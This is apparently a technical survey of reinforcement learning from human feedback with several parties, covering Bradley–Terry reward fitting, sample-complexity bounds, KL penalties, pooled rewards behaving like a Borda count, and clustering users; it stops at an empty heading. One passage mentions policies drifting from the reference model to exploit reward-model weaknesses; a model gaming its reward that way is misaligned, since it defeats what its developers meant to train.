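# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with several parties: theory that models each party's preferences

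## The standard analysis with one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model fitted to their choices gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual theory assumes that one reward function underlies all of the choices. In practice the choices come from many people who disagree, so it is unclear what a reward model fitted to all of them represents. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, call the usual premise the single-party assumption. They point out that under it the fitting procedure determines how conflicting preferences are combined, without anyone having chosen the rule.

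### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people wrote. They then ask people which of two answers is better, which most people find far easier than writing the ideal answer, and fit a reward to these comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model towards answers with high fitted reward. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. The prompt, the two answers and the person's choice make up one data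 point.

Theorists usually study this as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a context in each round and takes one action, which earns a reward but doesn't affect later rounds. Here the context is the prompt s, the action is the whole answer a, and the policy π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives that answer. This simplification leaves out conversations, where one answer changes what comes next. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the historical baseline for this theory, extends its results to such sequences, with the same dependence on the amount of data.

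The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. It makes the probability that answer a beats answer b a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(a beats b, given s) = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer a has reward 2 and answer b has reward 1. The difference is 1, and a wins about 73% of the time. If we add ten to both rewards, the difference is still 1 and a still wins 73% of the time, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since people compare answers to the same prompt. With a single reward this does no harm, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change which answer is best. Comparisons do determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling the original rewards to 4 and 2 raises a's winning rate to 88%.

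Learning a reward from finitely many comparisons requires restricting its form, and the baseline analysis makes it linear: r(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩. The features φ(s,a) are a list of d numbers that describe the prompt and answer together, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The features typically come from a language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues give d as 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice, developers keep training φ along with θ, but Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed to keep the mathematics manageable.

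Maximum likelihood then picks the θ under which the observed choices are most probable, that is, the θ that maximises the sum over all comparisons of

log σ(⟨θ, φ(winner) − φ(loser)⟩).

This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference in features as the explanatory variable. Any feature that takes the same value in both answers cancels, so the reward is again determined only up to an arbitrary constant. Zhu and colleagues remove part of the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

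Sometimes the raw data are rankings of K answers instead of comparisons between two. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward model to those pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the ranking as a whole uses the data more efficiently when there is enough data.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

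Offline data are a fixed set of comparisons, so the learner cannot ask about a pair that nobody compared. The standard measure of the learned policy is suboptimality, the gap in expected true reward between it and the best policy. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that guarantees a gap of at most a chosen ε.

The baseline result starts from the error in the weights. Write x for the difference in features in one comparison, and Σ for the average of the matrix xxᵀ over the n comparisons. When Σ is invertible, the estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

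‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a universal constant. (A small extra term takes care of the case where Σ has no inverse.) So the error is of order √(d/n), but in a peculiar norm, ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu). An error counts heavily in directions that the comparisons probed often and hardly at all in directions that they missed.

Shorthand statements of the result omit the constant γ, which equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)). Here L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of θ, so LB bounds the size of any reward. The number of comparisons required is multiplied by 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB = 1 and about 22,600 when LB = 5. The factor grows because when one answer nearly always wins, another comparison gives almost no information about how much better it is.

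A small error does not guarantee a good policy if the norm that measures it gives little weight to directions the comparisons barely tested. Suppose one prompt has three possible answers: a default with features (0, 0), an answer P with features (1, 0) and an answer Q with features (0, 1). Of every 100 comparisons, 99 were between P and the default, and one was between Q and the default. Σ is then diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. For a policy that always gives the same answer, coverage is the length of the vector Σ^(−1/2)φ, which is about 1 for P and 10 for Q. The coverage constant C* is this length for the best policy, and a large value means poor coverage. If Q is the best answer, the guarantee is ten times weaker than if P is. Because errors shrink with the square root of n, reaching the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

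Because the reward is determined only up to an arbitrary constant, features have to be measured relative to a reference answer, here the default. Otherwise, if all answers share a component that cancels in every comparison, C* can be infinite even though that component doesn't affect which answer is better. Subtracting a reference vector from the features removes this problem.

Suppose the fitted rewards are 0.5 for P and 0.9 for Q, with an error radius of 0.1 in the norm above. A greedy learner chooses Q, although the estimate for Q is based on a hundredth of the data. Pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, is to score each policy by the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. In the linear case, this score is the fitted value minus the error radius times the policy's own coverage figure. P scores 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 and Q scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1,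 so the pessimistic learner chooses P. It may miss the better answer, but it avoids choosing an answer because chance inflated an estimate based on little data.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers and prove that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 however large n is, while the pessimistic policy's shrinks like 1/√n. They connect the greedy policy's failure with overoptimisation, an effect other researchers had observed in experiments, in which the true reward rises and then falls as training increases the fitted reward.

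Why pessimism works takes only a few lines. With high probability the true θ lies inside the error radius, so the pessimistic score of a policy never exceeds its true value. Split the suboptimality into three differences: the true value of the best policy minus its pessimistic score, the pessimistic score of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, and the pessimistic score of the chosen policy minus its true value. The middle difference is at most zero because the learner chose the policy with the highest score. The last is at most zero because the scores err downwards. That leaves the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy, which is at most twice the error radius times C*. Hence, up to constants and γ,

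suboptimality ≤ C* · √(d/n).

The data needs to cover only the best policy well. Bad answers can go almost unexamined, since pessimism keeps the learner away from them. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. Among problems whose coverage constant is below a given level, no method can guarantee a better order in d, n or that level.

The required number of comparisons therefore grows as C*²d/ε². Leaving out γ and the other constants, with d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1 this is roughly 410,000 comparisons for C* = 1 and 41 million for C* = 10.

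The standard analysis depends on coverage assumptions, which critics have challenged. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that high-dimensional data rarely meet these assumptions and that such analyses wrongly treat policy training as an exact maximisation. Their own analysis follows training from start to finish and obtains a gap of order 1/√n under a weaker condition, in which the data come to span the feature space only gradually. The criticism has merit, but n here is the number of prompts for which the true reward is already available, so their analysis omits the step that matters most when people disagree, which is inferring rewards from their choices.

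### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers do not simply maximise the fitted reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning:

J(π) = E[r(s,a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. A small η means a strong penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that, in practice, a policy trained without the penalty can drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Zhu and colleagues view the penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy among answers that the data cover.

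The best policy under this objective has a closed form that reweights the reference policy, with π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s) · e^(ηr(s,a)). Suppose the reference gives a dull answer with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The good answer's probability rises to about 0.40 with η = 1 and about 0.97 with η = 5. Adding a constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

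The formula limits how far the best policy can move from the reference, a fact that researchers took some time to exploit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for each answer is between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference's, or between 0.37 and 2.72 times at η = 1. Answers that the reference model produces reasonably often must therefore be at least fairly well covered by the data, and the best policy gives no probability to answers that the reference never produces.

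### Faster rates, and what they assume

Since 2025, several papers have measured suboptimality on this penalised objective and obtained much faster rates. The rates improve because the penalty adds curvature to the objective. Without the penalty, a tiny error in the reward can change which answer ranks first, and the loss is proportional to the error. With it, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward, and the loss near the optimum is proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors fall as 1/n with n samples, so the suboptimality gap does too, and the sample complexity drops from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that reduces the number of samples from 10,000 to 100.

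The same effect appears online, where the learner collects feedback as it goes. Performance there is usually measured by regret, the sum of the gaps over T rounds. Classical regret grows like √T, but if the gap in round t is of order 1/t, regret grows only like log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved a logarithmic bound for a learner that observes rewards directly and adds a bonus to answers it is unsure about. For offline data, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reached order 1/ε in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, using a pessimistic method that needs coverage of only the best policy. They also extended the analysis to BTL comparisons.

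Bonuses and pessimistic scores take a lot of computation for large models. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that learning from comparisons doesn't require them. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and plugging it into the closed form still gives both the logarithmic regret and the 1/ε rate. This is consistent with the four-answer counterexample because the penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy close to the reference, and the offline guarantee assumes that the data cover the reference policy's own answers. Their regret bound still contained the eluder dimension, which measures how many new prompts and answers can arrive in sequence, each with a reward that the earlier data leave undetermined. It can be very large for rich classes of reward functions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) removed it from the bound in *When Greedy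 Sampling Explores*. Their proof bounds each round's loss by η times the expected squared error in the fitted reward, then uses the limited ratio between policies to show that data gathered under all earlier policies help estimate the reward under the current one.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) clarifies when the fast rates hold. It studies the simplest offline case, with S prompts, A answers and directly observed rewards, and gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Its coverage constant is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's.

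| Result | Feedback | Guarantee, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | comparisons, offline | gap C*√(d/n), no penalty in the objective |
| Zhao and colleagues | rewards, extended to comparisons, offline | samples of order η · coverage · log N / ε |
| Wu and colleagues | comparisons, offline | samples of order ηe^(2η) · coverage · log N / ε |
| Ji and colleagues | rewards, offline | gap ηSAC*/n under a strong penalty, √(SAC*/n) under a weak one |
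| *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* | rewards, online | regret η · eluder dimension · log(NT) |
| Wang and colleagues | comparisons, online | regret ηe^(2η) · log T · log(NT) |

N in the table is the number of candidate reward functions. All the results that depend on N assume that the true reward is one of the candidates and takes values between 0 and 1. Standard covering arguments extend these results to infinite classes of reward functions.

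These bounds have two limitations when the penalty is weak, that is, when η is large. First, the bound can grow exponentially in η. In the offline theorem of Wu and colleagues, coverage · log(N/δ)/ε is multiplied by 6ηe^(2η+1), which is about 120 at η = 1 and about 1.8 million at η = 5. Second, the fast rate is eventually lost. In the setting of Ji and colleagues, with SAC* = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the gap is of order η/100 until η reaches 10, and then stays at the classical 0.1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows a similar change in online learning with a finite set of answers, where regret returns to order √T once the penalty is weak enough. That paper leaves a factor of log T between its upper and lower bounds, and lists extending near-matching bounds to contextual and linear problems as future work.

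The fast rates also depend on measuring the gap ε on the penalised objective, against a policy that the penalty keeps near the reference. That policy may earn much less reward than the best answer would. Anyone who cares about reward alone still needs at least order 1/ε² samples, as Zhao and colleagues note. The fast rates do not contradict the 2023 lower bound because they concern a different objective, which is more realistic for most deployed systems.

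Experiments so far illustrate the theory but do not test it on language models. Wu and colleagues simulated six answers with five-dimensional features at η = 1. Greedy sampling converged about as fast as the methods with bonuses, with slightly higher regret. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a toy problem with three prompts, three answers and five candidate rewards, where rewards were observed directly. Greedy sampling did better at small and moderate η, but the method with explicit exploration overtook it at large η, where the penalty is weak.

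### Where the analysis assumes one person

The data model uses the same r for every comparison. When two people choose differently on the same pair, the BTL formula can therefore represent the difference only as random choice, with probabilities given by σ. An even split between two camps with firm and opposite views gives the same 50% as a population where everyone is indifferent.

The likelihood pools all n comparisons without recording who made each one, and the √(d/n) bound applies to the estimate's distance from a single true θ. If people's weights differ, there may be no such θ. In that case, the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates fails, and the fast rates also depend on that assumption. Fitting a separate θ for each person or group would give each estimate a true θ to approach, but n would then count only the comparisons from that person or group, and the figure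 of 410,000 above would apply to each of them unless their rewards have something in common.

The objective averages a single reward over prompts. It has no term for who gains or loses from an answer, so it doesn't need a welfare function, a rule for weighing one party's gain against another's. Suboptimality is measured with the same pooled reward, so a policy can have zero suboptimality and still be the worst available for some of the people whose choices went into that reward.

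## What one reward learns from people who disagree

The pooled reward is the single reward function that results when developers drop the labels saying who made each comparison and fit one BTL model to everything. To see what it estimates, suppose that each party, meaning a person or a group with one set of preferences, follows the BTL model with its own reward r_m, and that party m supplies a share w_m of the comparisons. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the probability that a beats b in the pooled data is a weighted average of the parties' probabilities:

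P(a beats b) = Σ_m w_m · σ(r_m(a) − r_m(b)).

The pooled reward generally differs from the average of the parties' rewards, Σ_m w_m r_m, because pooling averages the parties' choice probabilities rather than their rewards. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so once a party nearly always picks the same answer, a stronger preference for it barely changes the data.

### Two answers

In an invented population, 60% of people value answer A above answer B by 2 units, and 40% value B above A by 6. The majority picks A in 88% of its comparisons and the minority in 0.25%, so A wins 52.9% overall. With only two answers, the pooled fit reproduces that share exactly by setting A's reward above B's by log(0.529/0.471), or 0.12. But the average difference across people is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so pooling selects the answer with the lower average reward. If the minority valued B by 60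 units more instead of 6, the average difference would fall to −22.8, but A's share would fall only from 52.9% to 52.8%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need the grant.

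The average is a natural benchmark because comparisons determine each party's reward only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one party's reward shifts every answer's average equally, so the ranking stays the same. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under mild regularity conditions, only weighted sums of the parties' rewards have this property. Adding a constant can change a ranking based on the minimum or the product. The average still assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which is contested.

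### Three answers and a compromise

A pooled reward might also miss an answer that everyone finds acceptable. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrated this with three answers. Half the population gives A a reward of 1, C a reward of 1 − ε and B a reward of 0. The other half gives B a reward of 1, C a reward of 1 − ε and A a reward of 0. According to the paper, pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three answers, so the policy picks among them at random and earns less than 2/3 on average. Always giving C would earn 1 − ε. (The paper names B as the better choice, evidently a slip, since B averages only 1/2.)

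The comparisons are even only if people choose without noise. Under the BTL model, which the paper uses for its theorems, the pooled data reveal the compromise. With ε = 0.1, people whose favourite is A choose it over C only 52.5% of the time, because they find it barely better, while people whose favourite is B choose C over A 71% of the time. Overall, C wins 59% of its comparisons against A and, by symmetry, the same share against B. The pooled fit puts C ahead by 0.38, close to its true average lead of 0.4.

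Changing the rewards fixes the example. Let half the population give A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and let the other half give them 0, 1/2 and 1. The reward differences in the two halves are equal and opposite, so every pooled comparison is exactly even, with or without noise. The three average rewards are also equal, so the pooled reward represents the averages correctly. However, it does not show that B gives everyone 1/2, while A and C each give half the population 0. Maximising either the product of the parties' rewards or the reward of the worst-off party would select B. But a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time also gives everyone an expected reward of 1/2. The example therefore counts against pooling when the policy must settle on one answer, or when each answer must be fair.

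### The Borda count

With more than two answers, a single reward usually cannot reproduce every pairwise share. What it does reproduce follows from setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero. If the data contain every pair equally often, then for each answer a

Σ_c σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c),

where r̂ is the pooled reward and c runs over the other answers. The fit matches how often each answer wins in total, and it can get individual pairs wrong in the process.

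An answer's average winning rate against the alternatives is called its Borda count, after an election rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by this count, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value for each answer. In the proof, including the term c = a adds 1/2 to both sides of the equation and makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of r̂(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher winning rate must have a higher reward.

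The same paper gives an example in which majorities and averages agree and the pooled reward contradicts both. People choose without noise among three answers:

| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers a to b, the same majority prefers a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Yet a wins 60% of its comparisons and b wins 65%, because b beats c so often. Solving the equations above gives pooled rewards of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The fitted model therefore predicts that a beats b 46% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

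Since b's lead comes from its record against c, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large types of user and three answers. The first type gives the answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. When 2% of the sampled answers are the third one, pooling ranks the second answer above the first. At 4% the order flips, even with unlimited data. Such reversals are fairly common in real opinions. The same team estimated group rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them, including the top choice for 136. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a partial remedy from 2025, in which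 suitable weights on the comparisons make the BTL fit robust to near-duplicate answers, or clones.

If people choose without noise, an answer's Borda count is the average, over people, of the share of answers that each person ranks below it. However strongly they feel, the most a person can do is move an answer from the bottom of their own ranking to the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may be an advantage, since a policy that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

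Their experiment with real data uses two labelling criteria instead of two groups of people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for a model trained on both. They then fitted a distribution of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. Judging answers by the low end of that distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two variants, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't require a record of which criterion applied, but it does require assuming a statistical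 form for the distribution.

### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a reasonable summary of their preferences should rank the preferred answer higher. Social choice theorists call this condition Pareto optimality. A single reward fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons satisfies it if the reward's form is unrestricted and the data cover all pairs equally, because an answer that everyone ranks above another also has the higher Borda count. The linear rewards in the standard analysis are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

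In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a pooled linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. For BTL and each loss in a broad class of other convex loss functions, there are people and answers for which this happens, even when each person has a linear reward and reports a complete ranking without noise. Developers normally collect far less information than such rankings provide.

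The construction starts with three answers that have two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and a minority ranks them in the opposite order. For a 60% majority, the BTL fit has weights of about (0.27, 0). The construction then adds a near-copy of each answer, including c′ = (−ε, ε/2) for a very small ε. Majority members could have weights (1, 3), which give c′ a reward of ε/2, and minority members could have weights (−1, 0), which give it a reward of ε. Since c has a reward of 0, both groups rank c′ above c. The fitted weights give c′ a reward of about −0.27ε, which puts it below c.

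This happens because the large, contested differences among a, b and c determine the weights. The unanimous preference concerns a difference so small that it barely affects the fit, and a linear reward has no spare parameter to accommodate it. The example also violates a second condition: when majority preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can represent, the fitted reward should produce that ranking. Here the majority ranking is that of the 60%.

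Ge and colleagues show that linear rewards can still satisfy both conditions. Their procedure ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by majority, choosing among the rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards that produces fewer violations than the linear BTL fit on synthetic and real preferences. It is less clear how often reversals of unanimous preferences matter in deployed models. The proof depends on a very small difference in features, and developers usually train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than the theorem allows.

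### Why more anonymous data does not help

Even a better method cannot recover the average reward from the same pooled comparisons, as the two-answer example shows. The population with strengths of 2 and 6 picks A 52.9% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone values A above B by 0.12. A's average reward minus B's is −1.2 in the first population and +0.12 in the second. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons receives the same data in both cases, so it must be wrong about the average reward in at least one of them.

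Shirali and colleagues prove the general version for any continuous link between rewards and choices, whenever there are at least two answers and two types of user. In one proof, they multiply everyone's reward by, say, 100, then add indifferent people until the original population makes up only 1% of the total. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of the comparisons are coin flips. With larger multipliers the data approach pure noise, so no number of comparisons fixed in advance can guarantee a guess at the ranking that is even slightly better than random. The proof allows arbitrarily strong preferences and arbitrarily small groups, so limits on both could help in practice, although they wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the two-answer example.

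A little information about who made which comparison changes the picture. Suppose each person compares A and B twice, with independent noise. In the divided population, 47% choose A both times. If everyone had the same mild preference for A, only 28% would. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate the variance of the reward differences, written V, and then correct the likelihood with the approximation

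P(a beats b) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) · V,

where Δ is the average reward difference and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The method doesn't require anyone to know which group a person belongs to, only that the same person made both choices. The approximation works best when disagreement is moderate. In the two-answer example V is 15.4, and inserting the true average gives 0.97 for A's share instead of 0.53.

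If every type of user compares every pair, the average difference in reward can be recovered exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one person values A above B by 2 and another values B above A by 6. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are e² × e⁻⁶ = e⁻⁴, and halving the exponent gives the average difference, −2. In general, the log-odds of unanimous agreement are the number of types times the average difference. Unanimous choices become rare as the number of types grows, so more of the data is wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a reward first, must discard every comparison with disagreement to converge to the right policy. Fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the results avoids this waste but requires training and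 storing several models.

### Pooling as a randomly chosen labeller

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, once the model is in use, pooled training has the same expected effect on every party as a lottery in which, for each question, one of the people who labelled it is drawn at random and chooses the answer. The result assumes linear rewards, the same mix of questions in training and deployment, and a model that chooses between two answers with the BTL probabilities implied by its fitted reward.

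This again follows from setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero. For linear rewards, the average of x · (fitted probability − observed share) must then be zero, where x is the difference in features between the two answers. A party's expected reward depends on the model's choices only through the average of x · (fitted probability), so replacing the fitted probabilities with the observed shares leaves every party's expected reward unchanged.

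In the two-answer example, this model gives A 52.9% of the time. Compared with a coin flip, each member of the majority gains 0.06 and each member of the minority loses 0.18, so the population loses about 0.04 on average. Always giving B would gain 0.6 on average. The equivalence depends on the model choosing at random in these proportions. Training a policy hard to maximise the pooled reward makes it give A every time, which raises the average loss to 0.6.

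When people choose without noise and the mix of labelers is the same for every kind of question, pooling becomes what economists call a random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this rule is unanimous, meaning that if everyone has identical preferences, it chooses what they all want. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' theorem, which concerns people who agree on one pair of answers but disagree about others.

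A random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable average welfare in the worst case, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited losses in four data sets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in favour of an option but differed over how much they counted. The 2,387 annotators in the language-model data disagreed more about whether a consideration counted for or against an answer. Pooled training left some of these annotators worse off than random choice would have. The policy that maximised average reward did too, so pooling doesn't cause all of the harm.

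### When pooling does little harm

A pooled reward is still adequate in several situations. The simplest is when the parties share values, so that their rewards differ only by constants. The weighted average of probabilities then reduces to a single BTL model, and the standard analysis applies unchanged.

Pooling also works when reward differences are small, because σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4 near zero, and averaging a linear function's outputs gives the same result as applying it to the average input. If the differences in the two-answer example are a tenth as large, the majority prefers A by 0.2 and the minority prefers B by 0.6. A then wins 47.2% of comparisons, and the fitted difference is −0.114, against a true average of −0.12. But a difference of 0.6 means that a person asked repeatedly would pick the answer they prefer only 65% of the time. The condition therefore suits questions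 of style on which individuals waver, but not firm convictions.

Symmetric disagreement is less damaging than lopsided disagreement. Suppose half the population prefers A by 5 and half prefers B by 3, so the two groups lie equally far from the average of +1. A wins 52% of comparisons, and pooling correctly favours it. For a single pair, this is true whenever strengths are symmetric around a positive average, because the pooled share is then always above one half. But pooling estimates the size of the preference as 0.08 instead of 1. With a penalty of η = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the policy would give A 52% of the time, whereas using the average reward would produce 73%.

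Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled ranking of many answers matches the ranking by average reward. They treat each person's reward for an answer as the population average plus a personal deviation. The rankings match if the deviations are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer, such as a normal distribution. Political or religious disagreement generally violates independence, because someone who dislikes one answer more than average will probably dislike similar answers too.

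Even when no such condition holds, the practical loss can be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three artificial types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. The pooled reward agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons. Training on comparisons that all three types labelled the same way raised agreement to 93.9%. The experiment shows that disagreement doesn't always make a pooled reward useless, but it is weak evidence about conflicts of value because length is a single, easily learned feature.

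The strongest practical argument for pooling is that it reduces random error. With M parties and n comparisons from each, a pooled estimate uses all Mn comparisons, so its random error is of order √(d/(Mn)), while separate estimates have errors of order √(d/n). With 100 parties, the pooled error is a tenth as large, and each party needs to supply only 4,100 of the 410,000 comparisons in the standard analysis's example.

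But pooling also introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose a party's true weights lie at a distance of 0.1 from the pooled ones, measured in the same norm as the random error. Ignoring constants, separate estimation is better for that party only when 0.1 + √(d/(100n)) exceeds √(d/n), which requires more than about 330,000 comparisons per party. At a distance of 1, the threshold is about 3,300.

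## Who counts as a party

Estimating rewards separately requires deciding which comparisons belong together. Zhong and colleagues define a party as a persistent source of preferences that the learner observes across prompts. A party can be one person or a stakeholder group for which several annotators answer. Each party supplies n comparisons labeled with its identity, and the learner infers the party's preferences from them.

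This definition assumes that the labels exist and are correct. It also assumes that a party's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next, because a single reward has to explain all n choices. When several annotators answer for a group, that reward must describe each of them, so that it doesn't matter who answered which question. Someone must also fix the list of parties in advance. Zhong and colleagues take as given the list, the parties' weights and whose preferences are admissible, and they assume that nobody misreports.

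The list of parties can decide the outcome even when nobody's preferences change. In the earlier population, 60% of people value answer A above answer B by 2 units and 40% value B above A by 6. If the two camps are two parties with equal weight, the average difference is (2 − 6)/2 = −2, and B wins. If the larger camp registers as four parties, perhaps one per region, the average becomes (4 × 2 − 6)/5 = +0.4, and A wins. Weighting parties by population would prevent this, but Zhong and colleagues analyse only equal weights.

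### Clusters of users

If nobody has drawn up a list of groups, developers can record which user made each comparison and look for groups in the data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods that start from individual users. One gives each user a separate set of weights on a representation that all users share. The other is for users who have supplied too little data to estimate individual weights, and it sorts them into clusters and fits one reward per cluster. Using fewer clusters reduces random error but increases the bias from pooling users with different preferences. Sorting a user into the wrong cluster also makes that user's choices count toward another group's reward, a risk that does not arise when each user's group is already known.

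*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to keep the number of clusters small. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can hardly validate a separate policy for every user. The paper's method, PREC, produces K policies, with K chosen by the manufacturer. It first trains a network on motion data from all users to predict how the robot's state will change, without using any preference labels. It then holds this network fixed and alternates between assigning each user to the cluster whose reward best explains that user's labels and refitting each cluster's reward. A cluster with only two or three users could easily overfit, so every user also counts towards the other clusters with a small weight.

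The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave weights to three kinds of behaviour, such as stability and energy efficiency. Instead of comparing pairs, users labelled single short stretches of motion good if the weighted score exceeded 0.5 and bad otherwise. The clusters were measured with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. With 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.64 for two clusters and 0.54 for five. The best alternative scored 0.62 and 0.27, even though it was given the true behavioural features. The alternatives first estimated each user's preferences from 50 labels and then grouped these unreliable estimates, whereas PREC pooled the labels of similar users as it went along.

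Without label noise, PREC with three or five clusters also outperformed both a single pooled policy and a separate policy for each user on average utility, average utility among the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The effect of removing parts of the method varied by robot. On one robot, removing both the pretrained network and the small cross-cluster weights cut average utility among the worst-off from 0.48 to 0.19. On another, removing only the network gave lower average utility (0.64) than removing both parts (0.68). The study supports clustering when each user supplies little data, but only for artificial users whose preferences fit three features. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

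### Hidden types and MaxMin-RLHF

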